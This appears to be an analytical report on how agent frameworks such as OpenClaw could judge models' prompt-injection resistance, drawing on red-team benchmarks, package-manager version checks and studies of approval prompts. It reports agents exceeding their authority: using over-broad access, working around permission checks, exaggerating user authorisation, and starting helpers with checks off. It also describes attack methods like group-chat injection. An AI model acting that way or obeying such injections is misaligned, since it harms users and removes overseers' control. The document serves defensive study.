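The percentages do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing the bookkeeper would have neither advantage. On the other hand, the contest did not count attacks that worked but left a visible trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those.

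The conditions also varied between models. Participants chose their own targets, and 50 people made about 88% of the attempts. Each attack ran only once. Most models ran with their thinking mode off, and the organisers asked providers to turn off their extra filters. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design. The website hid the models' names, so participants could not favour one company, but the scenarios may still have happened to suit Claude.

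Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models to compare them on the same attacks. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, now did better than Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). This comparison isn't neutral either, because 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus.

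### The trend within a family

OpenClaw's documentation draws a narrower conclusion from the competition: "Robustness tracked capability within a model family". That is true of the three Claude models, whose rates it lists, but it does not mention the weak correlation across all 13 models.

The omission matters because users can also switch between families. Moving from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut the success rate by a factor of 2.6. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Haiku 4.5 cut it by a factor of 6.5, yet the documentation's advice to avoid smaller tiers would discourage that switch.

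The trend also rests on few models. Besides the Claude models, the researchers cite Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which was more capable and less vulnerable than Nova 1 Premier. Lite is a lower tier than Premier, so a rule against Lite models, like OpenClaw's rule against Haiku models, would have rejected the safer of the two. The Claude models were also tested under different conditions, with thinking on for Haiku and off for Sonnet and Opus. Of the reused attacks, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with thinking on and 35% with it off, so the gap between Haiku and Opus might have been wider under equal conditions.

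### The April rules applied to the same models

The name checks in OpenClaw's April code would have flagged only one of the 13 models in the contest, Haiku 4.5, which belongs to one of the two most resistant families. The checks had patterns only for Claude and GPT names, so they would have passed the Gemini, Grok, Nova, DeepSeek and Kimi models regardless of their results, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable of the 13.

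The size check did somewhat better. It would have caught Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign 70B if the user's names for them included the parameter count. Both are open-weight models, which were generally more vulnerable in the contest. But the check would have missed DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, which are also open-weight, because their names contain no parameter count.

The faulty check that labels any "gpt-6" name "Below GPT-5 family" would give the same label to `gpt-oss-120b`, an open-weight OpenAI model with no version number in its name. The Claude pattern accepts later versions, so Claude Opus 5 passes.

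Maintainers could correct the GPT pattern in one line and add patterns for other families, but they would still need test results to decide which names to include.

### What happens after 100 attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the competition's rates, this gives:

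| Model | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 | Attempts needed for an even chance | April name check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 139 | No finding |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 63% | 69 | No finding |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 73% | 53 | Weak |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 99% | 15 | No finding |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Over 99.9% | 8 | No finding |

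Even the best model in the table would be a poor sole defence for an inbox that anyone can write to. But a better model slows an attacker down, and an attacker who needs 139 emails is easier to notice than one who needs 8.

Real attempts are not independent, because some setups are much easier to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and never succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Suppose that attacks succeed one time in ten in 5% of setups and never in the other 95%. The average success rate is still 0.5%. But at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed in the weak setups and none would in the rest, so the overall chance of a success would be about 5% instead of 39%.

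Learning has the opposite effect. Participants could improve their attacks after seeing how the agent responded, and one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes. An attacker who already has such a template is likely to succeed more often than the average rate suggests.

Measurements of repeated attacks suggest that the formula overstates the danger of long campaigns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which 4.7% of single, very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in 10 tries and 99% in 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The 4.7% rate is much higher than the competition's 0.5% per attempt for the same model because the attacks were stronger.

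### Newer versions and conflicting tests

OpenClaw's maintainers recommend the latest generation of models as well as the top tier. A later Gray Swan benchmark, quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), gives some support for choosing the latest generation. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. The competition's reused attacks show a similar improvement at Google, from 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% with Gemini 3 Pro.

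OpenAI's models improved much less, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The other two, Terra and Luna, were at 30.4% and 43.9%. All three would have passed the April name check because their names begin with "gpt-5". A rule that accepted any recent model would also accept Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* lists at 60.8% and 60.5%.

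The GPT-5.6 models rank differently depending on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for how often hidden instructions succeeded, on average, against each model: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna was therefore the strongest of the three in OpenAI's test, although it was the weakest in Gray Swan's benchmark. The gaps in OpenAI's test are small, but they don't support a rule that would accept Sol and refuse Luna.

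*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports another comparison, which Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks aimed at stealing data, committing fraud or phishing for passwords. The attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

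Anthropic paid for the test and its own models did best, so there is reason for some caution about the result. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which should if anything have made them harder for other Claude models to resist. Both companies' agents used the same browser tools, but Claude ran in Claude Code and Sol ran in Codex, so some of the gap may come from the frameworks. With Codex's automatic review on, Sol's rate fell to 5.83%, and OpenAI released a new version of that feature after the test.

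The results for this one model vary widely:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan, one attempt | 3.1% |
| OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, with full access | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |

A maintainer who required a rate below 5% could accept or refuse Sol depending on which row they read. The requirement would also have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

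Safety also depends on how an agent works. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% across kinds of task, with up to 200 attempts.

### Changing the model inside OpenClaw

The most relevant tests for OpenClaw's maintainers keep the framework the same and change only the model. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to real test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and to a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 47 scenarios and reported the share of attacks each model blocked.

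| Model in OpenClaw | Attacks that succeeded (Zhao and colleagues) | Attacks blocked (Shan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | Not tested | 68.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 48.9% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Not tested | 17.0% |

The April audit would have reported none of these seven models, because their names either pass the Claude and GPT patterns or match no pattern, and none contains a parameter count. Yet the share of attacks blocked ranged from 17% to 83%, a far larger difference than between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the competition.

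The same model did best in both studies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in both. The middle of the ranking differed, with Kimi K2.5 doing better than GPT-5.3-Codex in the first study and worse in the second. One reason may be that many of Shan and colleagues' scenarios put the harmful request in the user's own message, whereas Zhao and colleagues put it in material from other people. But the results for hidden instructions also seem to conflict. Only 6% of the email attacks succeeded against Kimi in the first study, while in the second it obeyed instructions hidden in a file both times.

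A third study, *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), found similar attack success rates for three models: 37% for GPT-5.2, 35% for Llama 4 Maverick and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. A rule that preferred GPT-5 models would have selected the one with the highest rate.

In Zhao and colleagues' test of five models, every attack sent through a group chat succeeded against every model. OpenClaw labelled messages from other members of the group as coming from the user, so the models had reason to treat them as instructions. These attacks were 15 of the 18 that succeeded against Opus 4.6. The maintainers could prevent them by changing the label, but a minimum model requirement based on these five models would not have stopped any of them.

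In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a service built on OpenClaw. Attempts to spread from one computer to others succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in KimiClaw. Each test category had only about 16 cases on average, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. A model's results in one framework may therefore not reliably predict its results in another, even when the second is a modified copy of the first.

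### Small open-weight models

The contests and the OpenClaw studies tested mostly large models. The bookkeeper's nephew is more likely to install one with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the evidence on the safety of models that size is mixed.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) supports OpenClaw's warning about small models. It tested attacks hidden in technical documents that the models had to use to write compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% with Mistral-7B, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. But the three small models are also old and come from different developers than the two large ones, so the test cannot show how much of the gap is due to size.

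Among open-weight models, size seems to matter little. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven of them on official notices to pilots:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 63.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 27 billion | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 63.2% |
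| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 56.7% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison is rough because the models had different limits on how much text they could produce. Still, a user who replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion one would need a much more expensive computer and gain almost nothing in this test.

A larger model can be less safe than a smaller one. *RIPA* (2026) tested attacks on robots controlled by language models, with 100 runs for each type of attack. Every attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3 8B resisted every attack that openly told it to ignore its instructions, but two other types, which disguised the hostile text as part of the prompt's structure, succeeded every time. Because the paper tested only one model of each size, it concludes that size alone does not make a model safe and does not claim that small models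 are safer.

None of these tests supports OpenClaw's limit of 300 billion parameters. All seven models in the aviation test fall below it. The limit may be a convenient way to identify models that people run at home, which seem to resist attacks less well than the best commercial ones, but it cannot help a user choose among those home-run models.

A small model can be safe if the framework restricts it well. *SecureClaw* (2026) enforced its rules outside the model, and none of 2,000 attacks succeeded with any of five models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, completed 94.2% of its tasks, more than any of the others. This is an exception to the expectation that weak models lose the most usefulness under strict limits, but it comes from a single benchmark.

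### Mistakes without an attacker

A model that resists prompt injection may still be unsafe with tools when nobody is attacking it. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* recorded unsafe results in 7–10% of runs without injection, and attributes them to ordinary errors.

Anthropic describes three such errors by Claude inside the company, all of which its classifier blocked. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public website. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete unfinished training jobs. A user asked a third agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it can also do more before anyone notices.

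A model can improve on one safety measure without improving on another. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to that point on the external prompt-injection benchmark. But *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same release, says the model sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task and exaggerated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks off.

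*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests for some of these mistakes directly by checking whether agents made changes the user had not authorised. A requirement meant to protect the bookkeeper's clients would need both a test like that and one for hostile emails. With only the email test, a model that ignores every attacker could qualify even if it sends Lee's accounts to a different person named Lee.

### What a requirement could rest on

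Of these measures, only a test result directly measures a model's safety. Maintainers could still use a model's name to look up its result, but they should not judge the model by its name alone. They could test exact model versions in their own framework with its usual tools, then publish each version's score and test date. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the framework changed.

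The pass mark should be low enough to refuse only models that clearly do badly. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 2,200 independent attempts on each model to distinguish a success rate of 1.3% from one of 0.5%, but only a few dozen to distinguish 45% from 2.5%. The middle of the ranking also changes from one study to the next, so a rule that separated GPT-5.3-Codex from Kimi K2.5 would be hard to defend.

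A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If it resists all of *n* independent attacks, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of successful attacks is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attacks with no successes. At the prices that Koc and colleagues measured for the GPT-6 models, those would cost between about $60 and $330 per model, which a funded project could afford. Repeating the same few attacks would not be enough, because the attacks must be independent. In the Trajectory Labs test, none of the 720 attempts against Claude with auto mode on succeeded, but those were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the safer limit is about 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give.

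The scoring method can also change whether a model passes a safety cutoff. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and scored the same runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% under a set of fixed checks. Maintainers should choose the scoring method before they see the results, especially if some of their sponsors sell the models.

Developers can also train their models to pass a public test, and attackers can look for methods it leaves out. For this reason, Gray Swan shares most of its attack texts only with the labs and government institutes involved. An open-source project could publish its scoring code and a sample of attacks, then keep the other attacks private and replace them regularly. That would be less open than the rest of the project, and users would have to trust whoever held the private set.

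Users can give a local model any name, so the framework could instead run a short test on the model itself during setup, using harmless planted instructions and fake tools. If the nephew installed a small model as `office-assistant`, the framework could test its behavior without identifying the model. A test of 50 attacks could not show that the model was safe, but it would almost certainly detect one that obeyed half of such attacks.

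Refusing to run untested models would shut out new and obscure ones. Maintainers could instead start these models with limited tools and label them as untested. Size could help maintainers decide which to test first, since the small models that people run at home have the worst record so far.

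## What version requirements in package managers teach

Once maintainers know which models do badly, they have to decide what the framework should do when a user picks one. Developers of package managers, the programs that download the libraries a piece of software needs, have faced a similar decision for years. Many libraries work only with a recent enough version of a programming language. If the user's version is too old, the package manager can warn the user, refuse to install the library, or fix the problem itself.

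### How package managers treat a minimum version

npm is the usual package manager for JavaScript, pip for Python and Cargo for Rust, while the Go language has one built into its `go` command. With each of them, a package's author can state a minimum version in a file that comes with the package.

| Requirement | What happens if the version is too old | How the user can change this |
|---|---|---|
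| npm, `engines` | npm warns and installs the package | `engine-strict` turns the warning into a refusal |
| npm, `devEngines` | npm stops | The project's own file can ask for a warning instead |
| pip, `requires-python` | pip looks for an older release that fits, and refuses if there is none | `--ignore-requires-python` |
| Cargo, `rust-version` | Cargo refuses to build the package | `--ignore-rust-version` |
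| Go 1.21 and later, the `go` line | Go downloads a newer version and carries on | The user can turn off the download, but Go then refuses |

npm's *package.json* explains why npm has two rules. The `engines` field tells strangers what a package needs, and it is "advisory only" unless the person installing the package chooses otherwise. The `devEngines` field keeps the members of one team on the same tools, so a mismatch stops them by default. npm is therefore stricter when a team sets a rule for itself than when an author sets one for other people. An agent framework's maintainers would be setting one for other people.

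Cargo refuses to proceed in both cases. Rust's documentation says that this makes the author's expectations clear and spares users a more confusing error about invalid syntax.

### Why npm switched to a warning

npm used to enforce `engines`. In June 2012, its author, Isaac Schlueter, asked users whether anyone still relied on this (Schlueter, 2012, *remove "engines" from package.json?*). Many packages listed only the version of Node, the program that runs them, that was current when their authors wrote them. When a new Node came out, those packages failed the check even if they would have worked. As Schlueter put it, "no one can use it until everyone else uses it".

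The check could also make things worse. When the latest release of a package failed, npm looked for an older one that passed, and a very old release might pass only because it had no requirement listed. In Schlueter's example, npm chose the broken version 0.1.2 over the working version 4.8.12. OpenClaw's name checks from April 2026 had the same two weaknesses. They flagged GPT-6 because it was newer than the rule, and they passed Gemini 2.5 Pro because no rule covered it.

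Several users objected. One pointed out that programs would now fail while running instead of at installation. Tim Caswell needed a minimum Node version for his package because earlier versions had a serious security hole. Others said that authors should correct their own requirements and that npm should offer a `--force` option for the exceptions.

Schlueter made the change within a day. He let package authors enforce their requirements with a flag called `engineStrict`, but said he would remove it if they abused it. According to Yarn's *npm-install-checks*, npm's checking code dropped the flag in January 2015. Since then, only the person installing a package has been able to make `engines` binding.

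Warnings about unsupported versions are easy to miss. In *chore: use NPM engine-strict=true* (bmish, 2022), a contributor to release-it, a tool for publishing software, found many packages that did not support Node 10, which release-it was supposed to support. The project's automated tests had installed them anyway, with a warning for each. The contributor proposed turning on strict mode so that the tests would fail.

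### Why Go switched to a refusal

Go moved in the opposite direction. Before version 1.21, it tried to build any program, even one written for a newer version of Go, and mentioned the version mismatch only if the build failed. Russ Cox, who led the Go team at the time, says the main reason was to avoid unnecessary failures (Cox, 2023, *Forward Compatibility and Toolchain Management in Go 1.21*). Being told that your version is too old is frustrating when the program might work anyway, especially if updating is a chore.

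Cox argued for a firm rule in a design document (Cox, 2022, *Proposal*). Many developers already believed that the `go` line set a minimum version, so enforcing it would match their expectations. Failed builds also produced confusing error messages, because an old compiler reported valid new code as a mistake.

The more serious problem was that a program could compile and still behave incorrectly. If it depended on a bug fix in a newer release of Go, an older version might compile it without an error but leave the bug in place. The Go team was also considering a change to loops that could make the same code behave differently in old and new versions.

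This last argument applies well to agents, because a model's record of filing invoices correctly does not show how it will handle a hostile email.

Go 1.21 made the requirement binding and removed most of the work of meeting it. If a project needs a newer version, the `go` command uses a copy already on the computer or, if there is none, downloads one, then completes the task. A user who turns this off gets an error instead. Similarly, pnpm's *package.json* describes how pnpm, an alternative to npm for JavaScript developers, installs the version of Node that a package specifies.

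A package manager can automatically install a version that meets a requirement, but a framework can't do the same with models, because a stronger model usually costs money and may expose private mail to a provider. A sandbox is free, so a framework that automatically turned one on for weak models would need to refuse to run them only if the sandbox failed to start.

### Falling back to something worse

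pip looks for an older release for a good reason. An author can drop support for an old version of Python, and people who still use it will automatically get the last release that works for them (Python Packaging User Guide, *Dropping support for older Python versions*).

The method works badly when package authors also set a maximum version. In the forum thread *Requires-Python upper limits*, a developer describes installing Numba, a package that speeds up Python programs, on Python 3.10. The newer releases did not allow Python 3.10, so pip went back to version 0.51, which had no such limit, and then crashed without explaining why it had chosen that release. The Python Packaging User Guide now advises authors not to set upper limits.

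OpenClaw's list of fallback models could cause the same problem. Suppose OpenClaw had enforced its April rules for a user whose main model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and whose fallback was Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would have refused Haiku and switched to Gemini, which did far worse in the Gray Swan competition. A framework that refuses a model should therefore stop and tell the user rather than try the next model on the list.

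### Releases with known flaws

A recent release can also be dangerous, and package managers handle that separately. On npm, an author can mark a release as deprecated. npm then prints the author's message but still installs the release. One such message in release-it's test log was "Removed event-stream from gulp-header", with no mention that an attacker had used event-stream in 2018 to distribute code that stole cryptocurrency.

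The `npm audit` command checks a project's packages against a database of known security flaws and suggests updates. npm also prints a summary after an ordinary installation but does not undo the installation. OpenClaw's audit works much the same way, but users must run it themselves.

PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, lets maintainers "yank" a release. PyPI's *Yanking* says they should consider doing so if the release is broken, breaks a promise of compatibility or contains a security vulnerability. Installers then skip the release unless the user has asked for exactly that version. *File Yanking*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, explains that a yanked release should seem to have disappeared when someone tries to install it today, but a computer repeating an instruction from months ago should still install it, with a warning.

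Framework maintainers could treat models this way. If a model did badly in their tests, new users could no longer select it during setup. Agents already configured to use it would keep running and show a warning, so the bookkeeper's agent would not suddenly stop working because of a test result she had never heard of.

But her agent already has access to the client folder, so the exception would protect her routine and put her clients at risk. A compromise would be to keep the agent running but hold outgoing mail until she had read the warning. The two cases also differ in who decides. Python maintainers yank their own releases, whereas framework maintainers would be judging other people's models, some from companies that compete with their sponsors.

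### npm's block on install scripts

In July 2026, npm introduced a restriction that is closer to limiting a weak model than to refusing it. Packages had long been able to run scripts during installation, and attackers used these scripts to steal passwords and access keys. npm 12 still installs the packages but runs their scripts only after the user approves them (GitHub, 2026, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*). npm records the approvals in the project's `package.json`, so a team can share and review them.

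GitHub, which owns npm, prepared users for the change. A month before the release, it explained in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that the previous version already warned about scripts npm 12 would block and had a command to list them.

Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, calls the result a "soft skip". The installation succeeds with a warning, and teams that want an error can turn on a stricter setting. Some packages need their scripts to finish building, so if the user overlooks the warning, the program fails later, when it tries to load the missing part. An agent that lost its email tool without a clear message could fail in a similarly puzzling way.

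Before releasing npm 12, the developers also dropped a plan to reject configuration files that contained unknown settings. npm's changelog shows that it now only warns about them by default. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, says that errors of this kind can stall a security upgrade. Framework maintainers face the same risk. If the next version of OpenClaw refused the model that the bookkeeper's nephew had installed, he might keep the old version and miss its security fixes.

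### Python's block on system packages

Many Linux systems use Python for some of their own tools, and installing packages with pip can break those tools. *PEP 668* (Thomas, Klose and colleagues, 2021) proposed a marker file to protect the system's copy of Python. If pip finds the file, it stops with an error unless the user is working in a virtual environment, which is a separate set of packages for one project.

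Users can override the block with `--break-system-packages`. The name is deliberately alarming because the specification says the option should "carry some connotation that its use is risky" (Python Packaging User Guide, *Externally Managed Environments*). On Ubuntu, the error message explains how to create a virtual environment, the safe solution, before it gives the option and says what it might break. Hermes Agent's error message about context windows does not provide a safe solution.

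Some users disliked the block. In the forum discussion of *PEP 668*, one called it "lopsided" and said it would break ordinary people's installations for the convenience of Linux distributors. Another user built containers, isolated systems that can be thrown away and rebuilt, so there was little in them to protect. That user planned to put `--break-system-packages` in the build files. Deleting the marker file would also have worked, but the option would be more informative to anyone reading the files later.

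An easier solution for many containers was to use an official Python image. Python Speed's *Externally managed environments* shows that pip works normally in those images but is blocked in the Ubuntu 24.04 and Debian 12 ones.

### Git's ownership check

In April 2022, Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, began refusing to work in a repository that belonged to someone else unless the user had listed it under `safe.directory`. The change fixed a security flaw. A repository's settings can make Git run commands, so an attacker on a shared computer could create a repository in a folder such as `C:\.git`, and other people could trigger its commands unintentionally, in some cases just by using a command prompt that displays Git's status automatically (Git's announcement of the fix).

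One day later, Derrick Stolee's *Updates to the safe.directory config option* (2022) proposed letting users turn the check off completely by entering `*` instead of a folder. Git's *setup*, the note accompanying the change, gives two reasons. Some users had very long lists of shared repositories and found it tedious to enter each one. Others ran Git inside containers, where the user almost always differs from the owner of the files and Git cannot read the host computer's settings.

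The checks in Git and pip caused trouble in containers because they could not detect when the danger was absent. A rule against every small model would have the same fault, because it would also block assistants that have no tools.

### How often users turn refusals off

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of people who use `--break-system-packages` or set `safe.directory` to `*`. Git's developers mention feedback from "a variety of users", and the forum posts show what a few people planned to do. These accounts probably exaggerate the problem, since someone who created a virtual environment and carried on had no reason to write about it.

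A refusal can be worthwhile even if most people override it. In the earlier example with 10,000 users, each person who switched to a stronger model for $10 was $30 better off on average. The maintainers' $30,000 of work pays for itself once 1,000 people switch, even if the other 9,000 override the refusal. If each override takes two minutes, worth $1 at $30 an hour, about 1,290 people need to switch.

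The scope of each override also matters. Setting `safe.directory` to `*` turns off Git's ownership check for every repository the user opens, including any that an attacker creates later. A framework could instead require the user to name the exact model. Allowing `qwen3.5:27b` would then not allow a 4-billion-parameter model that the user tries later, or a fallback model.

Overrides can spread to people who never saw the original refusal. Developers often copy build files from each other, including the `--break-system-packages` option. If a popular installation guide for OpenClaw included an override, its readers would turn off the check before seeing any message from it.

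### Whether a framework can tell which model it is running

The `go` command knows its own version. Go also defines a strict order, so any two versions can be compared:

1.21rc1 < 1.21rc2 < 1.21.0 < 1.21.1

When Go downloads another version of itself, it compares the file's checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they do, with the one in a public database. A developer could still build a modified Go that reports a false version, but would gain little, because a program that requires a newer version might not work.

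An agent framework has much less evidence of which model it is using. It sends a request that names a model, and a server sends back text. The reply usually includes a model name, but the server can put any name there. If the framework connects directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, encryption lets it confirm which company it has reached, but it still relies on the company to report correctly which model answered.

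A proxy, a program that passes requests on to other models under whatever names its operator chooses, removes even that assurance. The bookkeeper's nephew could set one up on her laptop that presents a 9-billion-parameter model as `claude-opus-4-6`. He might do this innocently, to use a program that accepts only certain names, but doing it to get past a minimum model requirement would amount to an undocumented override. A dishonest reseller would be worse, because the bookkeeper could pay for a strong model, pass the check and receive a weak one.

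A framework has several ways to check more than the name, but each has gaps:

- **Checksums:** These can identify a model file on the user's own computer. But people use many compressed and retrained versions of the same model, each with its own checksum, and the program that runs the model may be on another machine.
- **Asking the model:** Models often misidentify themselves, and a proxy can instruct them to give a particular answer.
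- **A short safety test:** This measures how the model behaves under any name, but the server could switch to another model afterwards.
- **Signed replies:** A provider could attach a cryptographic signature to each reply that names the model. A proxy could pass the signature on but not forge it. This would need the providers' cooperation and would not help with most local models.

These gaps matter less if the aim is to prevent accidents. Someone who unknowingly picks a weak model has usually entered its real name, so a simple check will catch it if the maintainers' list is up to date.

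### Order, price and notice

Even if a framework has the right name for a model, it cannot rank models the way Go ranks versions. "At least version 1.21" has a precise meaning, but whether a model is "at least as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol" depends on the test used to compare them.

Updating Go or Node takes time but normally no money. A stronger model can mean a monthly bill or a new computer, so users have more reason to resist a required upgrade. But an outdated compiler mostly causes trouble for its user, while a weak model can put the bookkeeper's clients at risk. That is a reason for frameworks to be stricter about models than npm is about Node, at least when the agent can send mail.

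Minimum version requirements place a burden on users, so Rust's documentation recommends that authors publish a support policy, such as supporting the latest version and the two before it. Users can then plan their updates and are less likely to feel let down when support ends. Framework maintainers could similarly announce how often they test models and how long users will have to replace one that fails.

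### What a refusal achieves in open-source code

npm, pip, Cargo, Go and Git are all open source, so anyone can delete their checks. Their developers add refusals anyway, because most people use the official version as it comes. Removing a check from the code also takes continuing effort, since the user has to repeat the change with every update or go without the update.

A documented override, unlike a deleted check, leaves a record that is easy to find. A colleague who reads a build file can see `--break-system-packages` and ask why it is there. If OpenClaw required a line in the configuration file to run a weak model with email access, the bookkeeper or a consultant could discover what her nephew had accepted on her behalf.

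But maintainers control only the official version. According to Go's documentation, people who repackage Go may change its default for downloading newer versions. The companies that distribute OpenClaw in their own products could likewise remove or tighten a minimum model requirement, and their customers might never know the original had a different rule.

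## Whether warnings and approval prompts change what people do

If OpenClaw refused a weak model but allowed an override, the bookkeeper would see a message and decide whether to carry on. A plain warning or a prompt asking her to approve an outgoing email would leave her with much the same decision. These measures protect her clients only if she sometimes stops. Researchers have measured how often people stop, first in web browsers, then in programming tools, and most recently in a coding agent.

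### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic published the most direct test in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would start in auto mode by default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

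The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the fall could come from differences between people, because those who click quickly may see more prompts and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the planted prompt's position.

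In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are safe and even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them. The same users' 39% rejection rate for plans Claude presents for approval is more telling. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a change, whereas permission prompts repeatedly interrupt the work for approval of a single command.

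Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. About 62% had used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

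### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the study supports a change the company was about to make. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose.

Earlier research suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 laboratory study in which 53% of participants continued past a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who logged in with their own details did. In a later experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. So programmers probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own computers, though reaching 89% would take a very large correction.

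Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users did face real consequences, but they had chosen their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show that the mode caused the difference.

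The 89% may also be an overestimate, because the planted commands were easy to recognise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

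These results count against tool limits that depend on a person to approve exceptions. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with a simulated approver that rejected every attack, but a real one who caught one in seven would let most of them through. Flowsh's low number of prompts may matter more than it first appeared. A user would see the fiftieth prompt during the forty-second task at Flowsh's 1.2 approvals per task, but during the eighth at the 6.7 that the lax sandbox needed.

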